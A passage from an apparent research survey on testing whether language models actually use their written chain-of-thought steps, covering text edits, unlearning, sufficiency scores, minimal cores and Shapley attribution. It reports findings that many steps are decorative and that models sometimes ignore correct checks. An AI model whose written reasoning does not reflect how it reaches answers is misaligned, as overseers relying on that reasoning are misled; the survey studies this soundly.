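The earlier tables for the triangle chain assumed that the network cannot do the work of a missing line in its head. It may well be able to, since the question gives both legs and the 13 follows from them. Call this unwritten calculation H. The answer is then right if R is present and at least one of M, K and H supplies the 13:

$$Y = R \times \max(M, K, H).$$

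| Text removed | Answer if H works | Answer if H is disabled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| M | 30 | 30 |
| K | 30 | 30 |
| M and K | 30 | Wrong |

When H works, even deleting M and K together changes nothing. Deleting more of the chain can't remove H, because H needs only the question. The results in the middle column could come from a model that copies the 13 from M, one that always works it out again, or one that does both.

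A model that can't solve a long problem without its chain may still be able to recompute any single step from the text around it, so its failure without the chain doesn't show that it needs each written step. Kang and colleagues expect this even on hard tasks, because each step is much easier than the whole problem.

### Values present before the model writes them

A position in the text can draw only on earlier positions, so what the network represents at the end of the question cannot come from the reasoning that follows. *MicroLens* (2026) uses this fact to look for early answers in Gemma-3-4B, with tools that convert the residual stream at a position into a ranking of words. In one example, "Canberra" is the top-ranked word at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning.

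But the model might not use a value that a researcher can read from its activations. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country, so the model never had to name the country. From layer 12 on, a probe on the last token's activations identified the country at least 92% of the time, yet replacing those activations entirely did not change the answer. At an earlier token, where the model did use the country, replacing only the part of the activations that encoded it changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than a random replacement did.

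Probes can also miss values that are present. Merin compared prompts that differed in a single digit and could identify that digit at the last token about 80 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified it only 12 to 27% of the time.

Merin also tested two-step sums in which one result feeds into the next. When the model answered directly, replacing its whole state at the five positions after the first equation with the state from another problem almost never carried over that problem's intermediate result (0.2 to 0.3% of pairs). Replacing the state at one of the original numbers changed the answer as predicted in 88 to 90% of pairs. The model therefore does not seem to carry the intermediate result forward on its own. When the model wrote a chain, as in M and H, the tests could not show whether it had the result early.

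### A one-digit error that changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues gave the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B sums of two three-digit numbers, each with a written chain of reasoning in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. It states the sum twice more before the model answers the user. In 256 such problems, they changed one number in the chain and checked whether the next number changed to match. If 511 becomes 611, for example, a model that relies on the text should write 641 instead of 541.

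Across the five main steps, the next number was consistent with the altered one 39.3% of the time on average. The model relied most on the written text in the simplest steps, where it copies a result to the start of the next equation, and there it always copied the altered number. But when it restated the final sum, it followed an altered result only about half the time.

The number 511 appears twice before the model writes 541, once as a result and once at the start of the next equation. Changing the two copies separately and together gave very different results.

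| Number changed | Model's next result matches the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects by 69.5 percentage points, so the copies are highly redundant. The user's answer followed the same pattern. Altering only the last statement of the sum never changed it, but altering both statements changed it in 99.2% of cases.

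When the two copies of 511 disagree, the model usually uses the original value. It followed the altered text only 19.5% of the time even when Kang and colleagues also changed the earlier partial sums to agree with the altered first copy. Because the model tends to use the original value whichever copy is changed, the researchers infer that it draws on another source, probably the two numbers in the question.

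The pattern looks like a majority vote among the two copies and this hidden source, a value derived from the question. That would explain why the model still writes 541 when one copy is changed but not when both are. If the hidden source were a complete backup, like H in the formula above, the model would write 541 in both cases.

Kang and colleagues then studied how the model avoids an altered number. They recorded attention patterns from 20 unaltered problems and forced the model to use them while it read a chain with the second 511 changed. The share of results that matched the change rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. Patterns recorded from altered problems gave only 14.7%, so freezing attention alone did not cause the increase. Apparently, the model normally reads the second 511 but shifts its attention elsewhere when that number conflicts with its surroundings. If so, editing the text would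 understate how much the model relies on the intact text.

Replacing activations layer by layer supports the same conclusion. Changing the number in the middle layers (5 to 19) mostly produced the altered result, while changing it earlier or later mostly did not. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect the conflict, so a change introduced after them goes undetected. One wrong digit is enough to trigger this switch, whereas the self-repair of backup heads requires disabling a component.

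The two mechanisms also overlap. In many single runs, the model gave substantial probability to both the original and the altered result, so it was reading and recomputing to varying degrees. But the evidence for switching is strongest for this one step. When the model restated the sum, clean attention patterns lowered the share of matching results instead of raising it. In a distilled DeepSeek model, most steps followed the altered text nearly always or nearly never.

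### Removing a step from the weights

Editing the chain leaves H intact because the knowledge H needs is in the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore altered the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. For each sentence in a chain, they trained a fresh copy of the model to give lower probability to the sentence's content words, with a penalty for changing how it handled other text. They then asked each copy the question again without any chain. They counted the chain as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer.

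The experiments covered four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed 22 to 71% of answers, depending on the model and question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it changed more answers than inserting mistakes into the text did. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, for example, the rates were 40% and 16%. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, which tests everyday knowledge, unlearning changed 22% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 50%.

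The model answers without the chain, so the test concerns only H. In the triangle problem, a changed answer after unlearning M would suggest that the model's unwritten calculation draws on the same knowledge as M. It would not be evidence that the model reads M when M is in the chain. The test also works only on problems where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, which excludes those where written reasoning matters most.

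Redundancy can hide causes here too, since unlearning one way of getting the 13 may leave another. Tutek and colleagues say an answer may stay the same because the model has multiple reasoning paths, because the unlearning failed, or because the chain is unfaithful. They treat their rates as a lower bound.

Collateral damage from unlearning could instead raise the rates of changed answers. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, 95 to 99.5% of answers stayed the same on average, so general damage cannot explain most of the changes. Damage to closely related knowledge is harder to rule out, because a model that has partly forgotten a topic may change its answer even if it never used the sentence. Tutek and colleagues also found that stronger unlearning went with more changed answers (a correlation of 0.935) and took this as a sign that the chains were faithful, but the number of changed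 answers would also rise if stronger unlearning did more damage.

Sun and colleagues compared the unlearning test with text-based tests by training models to prefer chains that scored well on one measure, then checking whether the others improved. Training on the unlearning score improved text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on text-based scores improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48. Chains that passed the unlearning test also passed text-based tests about 95% of the time. We would expect these results if models often both read a step and hold the same knowledge in their weights. But the chains that improved most on one kind of measure were rarely those that improved most on the other, so the tests are not interchangeable.

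Sun and colleagues also warn that unlearning is unreliable for mathematics and code, because the same numbers and operators recur throughout both. Making "13" less likely may impair unrelated sums without removing the derivation.

### Interventional step credit

A mathematical step often depends on what the model has already written, which a test without a chain ignores. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, therefore keep the text before the step. They unlearn the step as a continuation of that text, leave the step itself out, and make the model answer at once. If $h_n$ is the question and all text before step $n$, $a_n$ is the original model's answer at that point, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the credit is

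$$c_n = \left|\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{unlearned}}(a_n \mid h_n)\right|.$$

For a one-token answer, a fall in probability from 90% to 50% gives a credit of 0.59, and so does a rise from 50% to 90%.

The score is based on the idea that a model begins to compute a step before writing it. If that computation also leads to the answer, disrupting it should change the model's confidence in the answer. If the earlier text leads to the answer directly, the confidence should barely change.

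In 50 correct chains from a 7-billion-parameter model, deleting the lowest-credit steps preserved accuracy better than deleting steps chosen by attention or by the model's uncertainty while writing them. Accuracy on unrelated problems was similar after unlearning high-credit and low-credit steps, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the difference between them. Li and colleagues also used the credit to train models to reason more briefly, which shortened responses by up to 62%. Replacing unlearning with a simpler perturbation gave similar accuracy but longer responses.

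As with truncation, the order of the steps affects the score, so K can get low credit just because M comes first. Since the step is absent during scoring, high credit doesn't show that the model reads the step after writing it.

### Features shared by both ways of answering

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare a model's direct answer with its answer after a chain. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. At the position where the model answers, they find the features active in both runs, subtract these from the residual stream of the direct run, and measure

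$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{intact}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{shared features removed}).$$

Across five models and four datasets, removing shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of randomly chosen active features. The effect on the answer given after a chain was similar. The amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

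These results are good evidence that the two ways of answering share some late computation. They fit work described in the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), in which a model tries to solve a problem directly while also following its written steps, and the two attempts converge in later layers. But features at the point of convergence resemble R, which every route needs, so removing them breaks the answer whether the model read the 13 or recomputed it. The test also uses only cases where the two answers agree, so some shared features could reflect the common answer, although Wang, Wang and colleagues report a check against features that merely identify the answer.

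### Reasoning without written steps

Some experimental models replace most of the written chain with latent steps, which are lists of numbers passed from one step to the next. Researchers can overwrite one of these steps instead of deleting a sentence. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six latent steps to zero and had the model compute the later steps from the altered one. On school mathematics, this changed at least 10 to 20% of answers in several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%.

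As with written steps, a low rate may only mean that other steps or the question supplied the missing information. Disturbing an early latent step often affected the last one directly, whereas in written chains the strongest effects were mostly from each step to the next.

Patching can sometimes separate such routes. In a task where each result feeds into the next, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) corrupted an early input and recovered much of the accuracy by restoring the activations at the latent steps. When it corrupted the last input, the recovery came from restoring activations at the answer position instead. The latent steps carried the intermediate result, while the last input reached the answer directly.

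### Separating "read" from "recomputed"

A similar approach for written chains is to intervene on the activations at the chain's tokens. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compares the damage from patching those tokens with the damage from patching control tokens. Apart from safeguards for small values, its index is the difference between the two divided by their sum, and "bypass" is one minus the index. If a model both reads the 13 and recomputes it, patching the chain may do no damage, in which case the model scores as a complete bypass even though it was reading the chain.

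Blocking attention to M is another option, but the information can still reach the answer through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, blocked the answer position from attending to the question. The answer position could still attend to tokens in between, which had already copied some of the question's content. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* likewise ignores a hidden step's effect on the stored activations of later steps.

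A better test would combine interventions on the text and on the network. The table shows the value a model should give for the third side, where "text removed" means removing every written source of the 13. The last column uses Kang and colleagues' method of freezing attention, so that the model cannot shift attention away from an altered number.

| How the model gets the 13 | Text removed | H disabled | Both | Every 13 changed to 14, attention frozen |
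|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it and cannot recompute it | Wrong | 13 | Wrong | 14 |
| Recomputes it and ignores the text | 13 | Wrong | Wrong | 13 |
| Reads it, recomputes only if it is missing | 13 | 13 | Wrong | 14 |
| Always does both | 13 | 13 | Wrong | Probability split between 13 and 14 |

The first three interventions identify models that rely on a single source, but they can't separate the last two rows, preemption and overdetermination. Separating those also requires the frozen-attention test.

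Unlearning could provide the "H disabled" column if researchers scored the answer again with the original sentence restored. A right answer would show that the sentence can make up for the lost knowledge, but a wrong one would be ambiguous, because unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to read or copy numbers. Researchers would therefore need to check that the altered model can still copy results in unrelated chains.

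## Testing which sets of steps are sufficient

A necessity test misses K in the triangle chain because M can take its place. A sufficiency test can find K because it disables M first. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of test in one score for written steps. Their online summary explains that a necessity test alone works for steps that combine with the earlier text in an AND arrangement, but can wrongly suggest that the model does not use a step in an OR arrangement.

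### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues test each step by early answering, a form of truncation. They cut the chain immediately after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of $y^*$, the answer, correct or not, that the model gives after its whole chain.

They do this four times, with the step in its original or altered form and with the earlier steps intact or corrupted. Let $s$ be the step and $C$ the steps before it, and let $s'$ and $C'$ be the altered versions. The necessity effect is

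$$E_{\text{nec}} = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s'),$$

the sufficiency effect is

$$E_{\text{suf}} = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s'),$$

and the True-Thinking Score is the average of their absolute values:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{nec}}| + |E_{\text{suf}}|\right).$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are corrupted. The two effects are 0.02 and 0.40, so their average, the score, is 0.21, about ten times what the necessity test alone would give. Because the score uses absolute values, a step that misleads the model can score as highly as one that helps it.

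To alter a step, Zhao and colleagues add a random offset between -3 and 3 to its numbers. If the step has no numbers, they delete it. In the earlier steps, they change only the numbers.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* uses sufficiency in the opposite way. It lowers a step's score if that step alone is enough to recover the answer, on the grounds that such a step duplicates information found elsewhere. This makes sense when looking for unique contributions, but it penalises redundant steps that the necessity test has already underrated.

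### The score on the triangle chain

Assume that altering a step disables it, and that the model uses an intact derivation of 13 whenever it has one. The chain R, M, K then gets these scores:

| Step | Text before it | Effect, earlier steps intact | Effect, earlier steps corrupted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | R | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| K | R, M | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K scores zero because M makes it redundant in the intact context and R is missing in the corrupted one. K matters only when R is intact and M is not, and the score doesn't cover that combination. M doesn't have this problem because early answering measures its effect before K appears.

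R also scores zero, even though every route to the answer needs it. Immediately after R, the model has not yet derived the 13, so it cannot give the answer regardless of whether R is right or wrong.

The credit therefore depends on the order of the steps. If the model writes K before M, their scores swap. If it writes R last, R gets 0.5 and both derivations get zero. In each case the credit goes to the step that completes the first working route.

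The result also depends on how the model phrases R. If R contains only words, corrupting the earlier numbers leaves it intact, and the scores rise to 1 for M and 0.5 for K. The sufficiency test then finds the redundant step, as intended. If R includes the lengths of the two legs, corruption may make it unusable and cause the test to miss K again.

K has only four possible contexts, and the score uses two of them. A step late in a long chain has far more possible contexts, but the score still uses only two. Shapley values instead average a part's effect over many contexts.

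### What the low scores mean

In the latest version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eight recent models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or lower, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. About 35% of steps were decorative in Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% were in Qwen3.6-35B. Intermediate calculations were the most common type of decorative step. R and K in the table would both be decorative by this definition, though one is necessary and the other redundant.

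On AIME, a harder competition, steps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a mean score of about 0.03, but 6.4% scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that only a few steps causally influence the answer, but early answering could produce a similar pattern even if the model used every step. Scalena and colleagues found that a model's confidence usually jumps at a single sentence. When it does, only steps near the jump can have a large necessity effect, because the model cannot yet give the answer at earlier steps, whatever they contain, and at later steps the preceding text already supports the answer.

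Pruning gives some evidence that the model can do without the low-scoring steps as a group. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH and had the model answer again. It kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If much of the low-scoring half had consisted of steps like R that the model needed, accuracy should have fallen further. However, later steps in a finished chain often contain the results of earlier ones, so a step the model needed while writing the chain may be unnecessary once the chain is finished.

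Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on pruned chains. On MATH, its reasoning shrank by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 88%. The abstract incorrectly gives the reduction as 66%.

The best evidence that some steps are decorative comes from checks that the model ignored. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a low-scoring check was correct but the model followed corrupted earlier steps to a wrong answer. This is close to the case that matters for K, where the derivation is faulty and the check is sound. The check might have failed to correct the answer only because it relied on other numbers that were also corrupt, as K relies on R. To test whether the model could use the check, Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps and added it to the activations at the check's tokens.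 In the most effective layer, this produced the right answer in about 51% of cases. In those cases, the check probably contained enough information to correct the answer, but the model had not been using it.

The same technique partly tests whether the sufficiency effect adds anything. On MATH, when Zhao and colleagues picked the high-scoring steps by necessity alone, the resulting vector changed the model's answer in 10% of cases in one steering test and 42% in another. When they used the full score, the vector changed the answer in 38% and 63% of cases. The full score therefore seems to select steps that differ more clearly in how the model processes them, though these results don't show that any particular step's score is correct.

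### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, when the model answered wrongly, giving it the chain would have led to the right answer. The probability of necessity is the chance that, when the chain led to the right answer, replacing a step would have made the answer wrong.

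They also define a joint probability. Let $A_S$ be the answer from the original chain $S$. Let $A_{S'}$ be the answer when the model keeps everything before step $t$, replaces that step with an incorrect one and writes the rest again. If $y$ is the right answer, then

$$\text{PNS}(s_t) = P(A_S = y \text{ and } A_{S'} \neq y).$$

If the original chain always gives the right answer, this simplifies to

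$$\text{PNS}(s_t) = 1 - P(A_{S'} = y).$$

In practice, Yu and colleagues check once whether the whole chain gives the right answer. For each step, they then generate several alternative continuations and have a model judge whether each one is valid, including whether it is logically coherent. If 8 of 10 continuations pass, the step scores 0.2. They prune steps that score below a chosen threshold.

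Sufficiency is therefore a property of the whole chain here, and only necessity distinguishes one step from another. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that the earlier steps always stay intact. The two scores also treat redundancy differently. The True-Thinking Score is an average, so a step can earn credit by passing either test. The joint probability requires the answer to be right with the step and wrong without it, so a step with a perfect substitute scores zero.

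The substitute text must also differ in meaning from the original step and from everything that followed it. When a researcher replaces M, a judge who applies this rule strictly also forbids K, so M gets the full effect of losing both derivations. When the researcher replaces K, M is still there, so K scores zero. As with the True-Thinking Score, M gets the credit because it came first. If the judge is lenient and lets the model write K again, M also scores zero.

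The method shortened chains for easy problems much more than chains for hard ones. When Qwen-2.5-72B wrote its own replacements, the average number of steps fell from 8.1 to 2.0 on GSM8K and from 9.2 to 5.1 on MATH, but only from 12.5 to 12.3 on AIME. Accuracy rose on all three, for example from 90% to 97% on GSM8K. Since the procedure prunes only chains that already reach the right answer, deleting steps alone cannot explain the rise. Some of the new text may have corrected wrong chains.

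### Minimal cores

A more direct approach is to look for a small set of steps that is enough. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's original answer. If the core has $|S^*|$ of the chain's $T$ steps, the redundancy mass is

$$\text{RM} = 1 - \frac{|S^*|}{T}.$$

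Testing every subset is rarely practical, so they use greedy deletion:

1. Start with the whole chain.
2. Try deleting each remaining step by itself and check whether the answer survives.
3. Of the deletions that preserve the answer, make the least harmful one permanent.
4. Repeat until every further deletion would change the answer.

Deleting steps one at a time takes at most 55 tests for a ten-step chain, compared with 1,024 for testing every subset. The resulting set is irreducible, meaning that removing any single step would make it insufficient, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the derivation M takes two sentences and the check K takes one. If the search deletes K first, it ends with R and both sentences of M, even though R and K would have been enough.

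Across four models and six benchmarks, greedy deletion cut the average chain from 9.9 steps to 5.3, a redundancy mass of 46%. The shortened chain gave the original answer in 86% of cases. It should have done so in all of them, because the search accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same. The models' answers may have varied between runs. If so, some accepted deletions were mistakes and 46% is slightly too high.

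The proportion also depends on the problems and on the definition of a step.

| Condition | Steps removed |
|---|---|
| Easy problems | 58% |
| Medium problems | 46% |
| Hard problems | 34% |
| Chain divided into sentences | 51% |
| Chain divided into numbered steps | 46% |
| Chain divided into paragraphs | 33% |

A paragraph has to stay if even one of its sentences is needed, so longer units make a chain look less redundant. Easy problems may have smaller cores partly because the question provides more of what the model needs. When the shortened chain had to preserve the model's probabilities for the possible answers as well as its top answer, the removable share fell to 34–39%, depending on the tolerance.

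A method that needs less compute than greedy deletion measures each step's leave-one-out effect once, then removes the steps with the smallest effects. Comparing the two indicates how much retesting after each deletion matters. The method that measures only once may delete both M and K, whereas greedy deletion retests after removing one and keeps the other. With half the steps gone, greedy deletion preserved 79% of answers on average, measuring once preserved 70%, and random deletion preserved 47%. Redundancy would produce a gap between the first two, though retesting could also help for other reasons.

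Chowdhury and Manocha also report that three steps account for 65% of a chain's total leave-one-out effect on average, and describe the support for the answer as concentrated. They acknowledge that steps that can substitute for each other can each have a low effect even when the group supports the answer. Redundancy can therefore make the support look more concentrated than it is. In the triangle chain, for example, R accounts for 100% of the total effect, although the answer also needs M or K.

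### More than one core

In the triangle chain, R with M and R with K are both minimal cores, each with a redundancy mass of one third. If a search returns R and M, the model may still have taken the 13 from K, so a step outside the returned core was not necessarily unused. Zhai and colleagues' truncation measure is more limited because it considers only openings of the chain, so it could find R and M but never R and K.

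One of Chowdhury and Manocha's examples has this structure. The problem gives two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, and asks for the sum of their squares. The core keeps three steps, which use an algebraic identity to get 100 − 42 = 58. The steps it leaves out include two that find the numbers, 3 and 7, and add their squares to get 58 again. The display correctly labels these two steps redundant, but they are also a second, shorter way to reach the answer.

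In the same example, both routes end in a sentence that states 58, and the model could probably copy the answer from either sentence alone. If so, the true minimal core is one step long, and finding it with the sufficiency test reveals little about the reasoning.

A researcher can look for alternative cores by excluding one core step at a time and searching again. The search finds R and K when M is excluded, but nothing when R is excluded. If adding steps never breaks a working set, then a step in every minimal core is necessary, a step in only some of them has a substitute, and a step in none never makes the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. Repeating the search once per core step identifies the necessary steps but may miss some cores. The same issue arises inside the network with low-overlap circuits.

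### Sufficient subsets of long chains

Nikankin and colleagues ran a similar search on much longer chains, from five models and two sets of mathematics problems. The chains averaged between 68 and 191 steps, roughly one sentence each. A subset had to lead to the right answer in at least four of five samples. They calculate its plausibility as the model's own writing, which they call attainability, from perplexity, a number that is lower when the model can predict a text more easily. For a subset $T$, the full chain $o$ and the bare answer $a$,

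$$\text{attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(T) - \text{PPL}(o)}{\text{PPL}(a) - \text{PPL}(o)}.$$

The full chain scores 1 and the bare answer scores 0. If their perplexities are 2 and 12, a subset needs a perplexity of 4 or less to reach the required 0.8.

Before searching, Nikankin and colleagues removed every step that stated the answer or was enough to produce it. On the larger problem set, DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model had 3,014 correct chains for problems it could not solve directly. The remaining steps were still sufficient in only 1,022 of them (34%), compared with 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. So in many chains, sufficiency had depended on a few sentences that stated or directly produced the answer. Some of those sentences may have been decisive calculations, since the filter removes steps that work out the answer as well as steps that repeat it.

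They then deleted steps from the shortest sufficient opening of each chain, starting with those that had the least influence on later text according to gradients. The resulting cores contained 18 to 31% of the steps in the opening, compared with 22 to 33% when steps were deleted in random order. The gradient order gave a smaller core than the random order in nine of ten combinations of model and problem set, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Since the order had so little effect on size, many chains may have several cores of similar size. Comparing which steps survive under different orders would be a direct way to find interchangeable steps.

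The cores may also be too small, because a test with five samples is noisy. A subset that leads to the right answer 70% of the time passes the four-out-of-five test on 53% of attempts. A long search gives such subsets many chances to pass by luck.

Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict core steps from activations, leaving out steps of intermediate importance to make the labels clearer. These probes were about 80% accurate. Probes trained on cores found by random deletion reached 75 to 83%, so the first probes' accuracy did not come simply from learning the gradient ranking.

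This accuracy limits how arbitrary the cores can be, because no probe can predict whether M or K survives if chance decides it. But the limit is loose. Even if 40% of the labels were random because they belonged to interchangeable steps, a probe that classified every other step correctly and half of the interchangeable ones would still be 80% accurate.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect what a particular model uses. Activations from one model predicted the labels for another model's chains about as well as the second model's own activations did. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that different models represent importance consistently. But the probes may detect a step's role in the mathematical argument, which any competent model could recognise, rather than whether the model that wrote the step relied on it.

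### Why changing one step had almost no effect

In a separate experiment, Nikankin and colleagues changed one step at a time and left the rest of the chain intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler of the same length ("Let me think..."), or paraphrased it. They also replaced its activations with an average taken from the same step inserted into ten unrelated chains. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the right answer.

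The cores make it less likely that the models ignored their chains, which could also explain this result. The models mostly failed on these problems without a chain, and once the search had reduced a chain to its core, none of the remaining steps could be removed. So a step can be necessary in the core even if it can be removed from the full text, just as K becomes essential after M is removed.

A step could also stay in the core because deleting it would make the text too implausible, but this probably explains few cases. On the MATH problems, the cores hardly changed in size when Nikankin and colleagues varied the attainability threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, and grew only at 0.99.

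The comparison does not show how the model makes up for a missing step in the full chain. Another written step might supply the same content, or the model might work it out again from the surrounding text, which is harder when only the core is left. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler usually left the answer unchanged, but it generally altered the activations at later steps more than paraphrasing the step did.

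## Dividing credit among interchangeable parts

A search for a minimal core returns either R and M or R and K, depending on which derivation it deletes first. The Shapley value instead divides the credit for the answer among all three lines. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Here the players are parts of the model's reasoning, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present.

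### Averaging over every order

The Shapley method starts with none of the parts and adds them one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in the output when it is added, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The parts of the triangle chain can be added in six orders.

| Order of adding | R adds | M adds | K adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, M, K | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R, K, M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
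| M, R, K | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M, K, R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K, R, M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K, M, R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

For $n$ parts, the same average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ of the other parts, including the empty set. One divided by the denominator is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. The values add up to the effect of removing everything, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part that never changes the output gets zero. If the measure is a sum of two others, so are the values. No other division has all four properties.

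The Banzhaf index gives every combination of the other parts the same weight. M matters in only one of the four combinations of R and K (R present, K absent), so it scores 1/4. R matters in three of the four combinations of M and K, so it scores 3/4.

| Score | R | M | K | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |

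A line that contributes nothing to the answer scores zero in every row, so the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index distinguish M and K from such a line.

### How credit shrinks as copies multiply

Suppose the chain contains $m$ interchangeable derivations of the 13. A derivation gets credit only if R comes first in the order and that derivation comes second, so its Shapley value is

$$\frac{1}{m+1} \times \frac{1}{m}.$$

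| Derivations | Shapley value of each | All derivations together | R | Banzhaf index of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

A researcher who kept only parts with a Shapley value above 0.05 would keep all the derivations if there were three but discard them all if there were five, even though the answer would still need one of them. The derivations' combined value also falls as their number grows, because with many derivations at least one is nearly always added before R.

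If the copies didn't need R, the total would stay the same and each copy would get an equal share. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves this for groups of $m$ identical attempts at a problem, each of which gets $1/m$ of the group's value. Giving repeated solutions less credit is useful there because the aim is to train models to reason in more diverse ways. In attribution, it makes a small share ambiguous, since the share could belong to a minor contributor or to one of many copies of a major one.

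In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) deliberately give duplicates no credit. Their score measures how much information a passage provides about the output beyond the rest of the prompt. They argue that repetition should not look like independent support. For example, if two people tell a traveller to turn left, they want an explanation to credit mainly the first person. But their own result for exact duplicates gives both passages zero. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the original passages' scores unchanged, which cannot hold when the added text copies one of those passages.

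### Scoring pairs and groups

Different arrangements can produce equal Shapley values. Two parts get 1/2 each whether they are combined by AND, by OR or additively. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly points out that two identical models both get positive credit, which doesn't show that either could replace the other.

An interaction index scores a pair of parts instead. For parts $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of others, it starts from

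$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S),$$

and averages this over the possible sets $S$, using either Shapley-style or equal weights. Because it counts additions, its sign is the opposite of the earlier $I_{ij}$: parts that substitute for each other get a negative score, and parts that need each other get a positive one.

For M and K, $\Delta$ is 0 without R and −1 with R, so the index, which averages the two, is −1/2. For R and M, $\Delta$ is 1 without K and 0 with K, so the index is 1/2. Removing pairs from the full chain missed this dependence between R and M because K was always present.

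The extra information matters because two parts can get the same credit even though the model needs only one of them. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a diagnosis follows either from A and B together or from C alone. C gets 2/3 of the credit and A and B get 1/6 each, the same split as for R, M and K. But the model can reach the diagnosis without C by using A and B, whereas it can't reach its answer without R.

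| | R needed, with M or K | C alone, or A with B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | R 2/3, M 1/6, K 1/6 | C 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6 |
| Pairs that need each other (+1/2) | R and M; R and K | A and B |
| Pairs that can substitute (−1/2) | M and K | C and A; C and B |

Pairwise scores also shrink as the number of copies grows. With five derivations, the Shapley-style index for any two of them is only −1/20, because two derivations affect each other's credit only when the other three are absent. Scores for larger sets would reveal the whole group, but there are far more of them to estimate. *ProxySPEX* (2025) makes this manageable by searching for a sparse set of interactions in a language model, from which it can calculate both Banzhaf and Shapley indices.

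A simpler method is to treat all the derivations as one part, D. The answer then needs both R and D, so each gets 1/2, and the score no longer depends on the number of copies. However, it is hard to know which parts to group.

### Attribution to passages in a prompt

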